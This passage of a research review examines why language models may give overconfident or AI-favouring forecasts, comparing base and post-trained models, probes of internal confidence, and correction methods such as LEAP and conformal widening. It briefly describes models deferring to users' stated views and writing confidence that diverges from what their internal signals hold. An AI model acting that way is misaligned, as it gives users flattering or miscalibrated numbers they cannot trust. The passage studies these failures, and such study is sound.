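The table also can't show whether the founder persona changed the model's estimate or the question it was answering. Two more conditions would help distinguish these. In one, the researchers would ask the model, without a persona, what a typical founder would forecast. In the other, they would keep the founder persona but ask for the most accurate forecast possible, even if a founder would disagree. Answers of about 36% in the first condition and 30% in the second would suggest that the original persona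 prompt mainly led the model to imitate a founder. If both answers were around 36%, that explanation would be less convincing.

To test the effect of the user's opinion separately, the researchers could state one view well above the model's usual forecast, such as 45%, and one well below it, such as 15%, attributing each to the user in some runs and to someone else in others. A model that defers to users would move its forecast towards both views, and further when the view is the user's. Moving readily towards 45% but hardly at all towards 15% would suggest a bias in favour of AI.

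If the model also gave a 90% interval each time, the repeated runs could reveal overconfidence before anyone knew the outcome. Suppose the intervals are six percentage points wide and centred on the point forecasts, which vary between runs with a standard deviation of four percentage points. On average, at most about 55% of the intervals would then contain the adoption rate, whatever it turned out to be. A model that behaved this way on many questions couldn't reach 90% coverage, even if its average forecast were always right.

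## Evidence from training stages, internal signals and correction methods

When a model wrongly forecasts that 40% of firms will use AI next year, the error could have entered at three points. The model may have learned exaggerated claims about AI from its training text. Post-training may have raised its estimates or narrowed its ranges. Or the model may have a reasonable estimate internally but write down a more certain one. These explanations predict different things:

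| Where the error enters | Base model | Post-trained model | Internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Has the error | Has about the same error | Contain the error |
| Post-training | Has little or no error | Has the error | May contain the error |
| Writing the number | May have the error | Has the error | More accurate than the written number |

A high centre and a narrow range may also have different origins, so researchers need to test them separately.

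### Comparing base and post-trained models

Researchers can put the same questions to a base model and to the assistant trained from it. Both have the same architecture and pretraining data, so differences in their answers should come from post-training.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, used this method to study geopolitical bias in seven pairs of models. The models read about disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no clear preference for or against China, with average log-odds equivalent to a 46% chance of choosing it. After post-training, the equivalent figure was 95%. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model towards China if the developer was Chinese and away from it if the developer was Western. Six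 out of seven could be due to chance (p = 0.125), but the change in Qwen is much too large for chance to explain.

A study of attitudes to AI, which this one didn't test, would face some of the same difficulties. Base models may not answer in the required format. For example, the base version of Mistral's model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%. Bladon and Bent also accept that a base model that looks neutral may have a preference their questions don't reveal. A model published as a base version may also have had some instruction-style training, and they suspect this is true of GLM 4.

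### OptimismBench and the alignment effect

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, compared base and post-trained models on probability estimates. They wrote 60 pairs of questions about everyday life, study, projects, business, policy and health. One question in each pair asks for the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and the other for the probability of not achieving it. The two answers should add up to 100%. The researchers define a score called Skew, in percentage points:

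Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Positive scores are labeled optimistic and negative scores pessimistic. Of 16 post-trained models, 14 had positive scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 −7.7. When the question stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly.

The formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so the score doesn't measure optimism in the usual sense. Swapping the two answers leaves it unchanged. A model that gives success 70% and failure 15% scores −15, as does one that gives success 15% and failure 70%. A model that gives success 90% and failure 10% scores zero, however unlikely success really is.

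A positive score instead means that a model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave good outcomes a probability of about 57% on average and bad ones about 56%. Cho and Koshiyama recognise that the model inflates both probabilities, but still label it optimistic.

This tendency could look like a bias in favour of AI, because people usually ask whether AI will reach some level, not whether it will fall short. A model might give a 60% chance that adoption will pass 25% and a 50% chance that it won't. Someone who asked only the first question would get a higher forecast than the two answers together justify. Testers should therefore ask both questions.

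What the paper calls the alignment effect is the change in this score after post-training. The researchers measured it in eleven pairs of base and post-trained models:

| Model family | Pairs | Change in Skew after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

Post-training changed the probabilities a great deal, but in opposite directions for different developers. It moved the sum of the two answers closer to 100% in five pairs and further from it in six. Some of the base models' scores are uncertain because many of their replies were not in a readable format. Only 11% of the Mistral base model's replies and about 60% of those from the two larger Llama base models were usable.

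The study has no outcomes to compare the probabilities with, so it can't show whether any of these models was overconfident. It also has no separate results for questions about AI.

### Which stage produces which error

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped instruction data between two model families and then tested the models for cognitive biases known from human psychology. The biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data, the opposite of what the geopolitical study found.

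Vo and colleagues also followed one model through its training. The base model had a strong preference in 17.8% of the measured cases, rising to 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after training on tasks with checkable answers. But the share of cases in which a preference persisted when the researchers changed the scenario stayed close to the base model's 9.8%, so most of the preferences added later depended on the scenario. A preference for AI could be of either kind, so researchers would need to vary the scenario as well as compare the training stages.

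*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) provides more evidence that post-training affects how models express uncertainty. Nearly all the base models it tested, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered factual and mathematical questions directly. The study measured confidence by how often a model gave answers with the same meaning, rather than by a percentage the model wrote down. When base models reasoned before answering mathematical questions, they became underconfident.

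Post-training can also make estimates more biased and less varied at the same time. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) covers models' estimates of how toxic people find a piece of text. Post-trained models had a larger systematic error than base models of the same size, and their estimates varied much less. The paper describes this as soft evidence because the experiment didn't vary the parts of post-training separately. The same change in a forecast of AI adoption would move the centre further from the truth and narrow the range.

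No published study seems to have compared estimates of AI salaries, degree counts or adoption rates from matching base and post-trained models. Trabelsi and colleagues leave the origin of the errors they found to future work. The closest comparison is in *SoundnessBench* (2026), where a base model and a post-trained model from the Qwen3.5 family judged 327 research proposals that experts had rated. Both models rated the proposals far too favourably, and by almost the same amount. They correctly classified about 19% of the weak proposals and about 93% of the strong ones.

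A harsher prompt had a much larger effect than post-training. With it, the base model recognised 99% of the weak proposals but only 3% of the strong ones, while the post-trained model recognised 89% and 17%. This is evidence that post-training does not cause all overoptimism, but it comes from one pair of models, and judging a proposal is different from forecasting a number. In the Llama comparison described earlier, post-training made overshoots on artificial epidemics much worse, so its effect may depend on the task.

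### Confidence in a model's internal states

A model might also lose information about its uncertainty when it writes an answer. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers without changing the model.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast would be correct. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. It answered questions about news events in a few words and stated its confidence. Its answers were right 70% of the time when it stated about 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%.

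The researchers compared the probes with the stated confidence on two measures, expected calibration error and AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so assigning confidence at random would score 0.5.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
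| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The probes were much better calibrated than the stated confidence, but the comparison favors them because the researchers trained each probe on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes and left the stated confidence uncorrected. They could have used the same forecasts to adjust it, for example by changing every 93% to 70%. This can lower the calibration error without changing how the answers rank by confidence, so it leaves the AUROC essentially unchanged.

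For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the probe and the stated confidence had almost the same AUROC, so a simple adjustment to the stated confidence might have worked as well as the probe. In a separate test on mathematics, the researchers adjusted the stated confidence of a model that had received calibration training. Its calibration error was then 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143.

GLM-4.5-Air provides better evidence that its internal state contained information missing from its stated confidence. Its probe had a higher AUROC than its stated confidence, even after the researchers removed cases where the written reasoning had already revealed a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the difference after a similar check could have been due to chance.

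Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger Eternis model answer without writing any reasoning. It gave its usual answer to 67% of the test questions, and its stated confidence barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.90), so written reasoning can't explain most of that confidence. Written reasoning did make the model put more probability on its leading answer in about two thirds of the questions, which fits the argument by Epstein and colleagues that a single chain of reasoning narrows the range of answers a model considers.

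### Ranges for numbers

The Eternis answers were mostly short pieces of text. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tested whether probes could recover ranges for numerical predictions. They gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and had it generate the next number 100 times. They then trained probes to predict the quantiles of those 100 numbers from the model's activations before it wrote the first digit.

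On artificial series, the probes' 90% ranges contained 90.5–91.3% of the numbers the model produced. On real series, such as births and air passengers, the figure was 88.5%. It fell to 82.1% for datasets the probes hadn't seen in training, and to 67.7% for probes trained only on artificial series.

These figures measure how often the probe's ranges contain the model's own forecasts rather than the actual outcomes. If a model always forecasts AI adoption of 38–42% and the true figure is 25%, an accurate probe will reproduce that narrow, wrong range. The experiment shows that the spread of a model's forecasts exists before it starts writing, but it does not show that the spread is wide enough.

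The FermiEval experiment described earlier is more direct evidence that a model can lose information about its uncertainty when it writes a range. Ranges built from GPT-4o-mini's answer probabilities had better coverage than the ranges it wrote. A similar test on AI adoption would compare three ranges for each question with the outcome: the written interval, the spread of repeated point forecasts, and a range from a probe trained on past outcomes.

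### Judging each piece of evidence separately

Researchers can also try to correct forecasts without knowing where the errors come from. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the language model interprets the evidence but doesn't make the final forecast. LEAP stands for Likelihood Elicitation and Aggregation for Probabilistic forecasting. For a numerical question, it works as follows:

1. A search system collects the evidence, and no one adds to it afterwards.
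2. LEAP sets a prior, a probability distribution for the answer before considering the evidence. It calculates the prior from past data if reliable figures exist. Otherwise, it asks the language model for one without showing it any evidence.
3. The language model reads each piece of evidence separately. It reports what value the evidence points to and how strong the evidence is, which LEAP converts into a mean and a standard deviation.
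4. LEAP groups pieces of evidence from the same source and keeps one from each group. It can also repeat a query and give the evidence less weight if the answers disagree. If the prior comes from past data, it discards values more than four standard deviations from the prior's mean.
5. A formula combines the prior with the remaining evidence to produce the posterior, the final probability distribution. The forecast's quantiles come directly from this distribution.

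In its simplest form, the formula weights each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. The posterior mean is the weighted average, and the posterior standard deviation is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight. Here is an invented example for AI adoption:

| Input | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Prior from past Census figures | 22% | 4 points |
| Survey of firms' plans | 25% | 3 points |
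| AI vendor's report | 30% | 8 points |
| **Posterior** | 24.4% | 2.3 points |

The resulting 90% interval is 20.6–28.2%. Without the vendor's report, the mean would be 23.9%, so the report raised the forecast by half a point. The grouping in step 4 matters because the formula treats every piece of evidence as independent. If three news articles repeated the survey and LEAP counted it three times, the interval would shrink from 7.6 to 5.1 points without any new information.

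Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with asking the same model to read all the evidence in one prompt and give a forecast. The next table shows the calibration error on a subset of their questions:

| Method | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.184 |
| One prompt, with the same prior as LEAP | 0.151 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.158 |
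| LEAP without repeated queries | 0.122 |
| LEAP | 0.088 |

A separate measure of overconfidence, which counts only the cases where confidence exceeded accuracy, fell from 0.317 to 0.150. Giving the one-prompt method the same prior produced about a third of the improvement in calibration error. LEAP processed about twice as much text as the basic prompt, but averaging two one-prompt forecasts with the same prior, which processed a similar amount, lowered calibration error only to 0.147.

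These calibration figures concern the model's confidence in its preferred option, so they don't show whether LEAP's numerical intervals have the right coverage. On numerical questions, a version of the continuous ranked probability score improved for all five models tested, but by very different amounts. It fell from 0.541 to 0.020 for GPT-5.4-mini and only from 0.259 to 0.258 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The benchmark also includes questions that require finding existing information, and these questions may be easier to answer from separate pieces of evidence than questions about the future.

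### Updating a written summary

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested a less formal way to organise evidence. A model searches the web in up to ten steps, updating a written summary of its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and any open questions. The final forecast is the average of five separate runs.

Murphy tested three models on 400 yes-or-no forecasting questions, using a Brier Index on which a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Adding the summary raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 70.2 to 73.2 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 70.3 to 72.2. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4 points, which could be due to chance.

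The summary also made the runs agree more. On questions from prediction markets, the typical standard deviation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs fell from about nine percentage points to three. The average forecast became more accurate, but anyone who used the spread between runs to measure uncertainty would get a much narrower range.

In another test on 80 questions, Murphy replaced the model's updates with a formula more like LEAP's. The model rated how typical each set of search results would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and Murphy combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. The best version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the written summary, and its calibration was slightly worse. The formula worked best when Murphy reduced the weight of the evidence to about a third, possibly because different searches had found overlapping information.

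This result doesn't directly contradict LEAP's. LEAP was compared with a single prompt containing all the evidence, while the formula in Murphy's test was compared with a model that had revised its forecast throughout the search. The two methods also obtain their ratings differently. But Murphy's test shows that using Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee a better forecast if the model judges the evidence poorly.

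### Wide intervals with a biased centre

None of these methods necessarily removes a bias in favour of AI. Suppose that the prior and both pieces of evidence in the invented LEAP example were three points too high. The posterior would also be three points too high, and its interval would be just as narrow. More evidence with the same bias would narrow the interval further around the wrong value.

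Conformal adjustment, which widens intervals based on past errors, would correct the intervals' coverage but not their centre. Suppose a model's forecasts of AI adoption are eight points too high on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of two points. Widening both ends equally until the intervals contain 90% of outcomes would make them about 21 points wide. Lowering every forecast by eight points first would reduce the required width to about 6.6 points. The average interval score, where lower is better, would be about 23 with widening alone and about 8 with the lower centre. Widening would not help a manager who used only the point forecast.

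A successful correction also doesn't identify the cause of an error. Subtracting eight points would work equally well whether the model had learned the excess from enthusiastic articles, acquired it in post-training or added it when writing the number. Similarly, a prior can make a forecast less extreme whatever made it extreme, so LEAP's much worse calibration without the prior doesn't show that the original forecasts were overconfident because the model ignored past data.

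To identify the cause, researchers would have to change one training stage and keep the others fixed. For example, they could train copies of the same base model on preference data with and without answers that favour AI. They could then ask each copy to forecast the adoption rates of AI and a comparable technology, and measure the centre and width of the forecasts separately.
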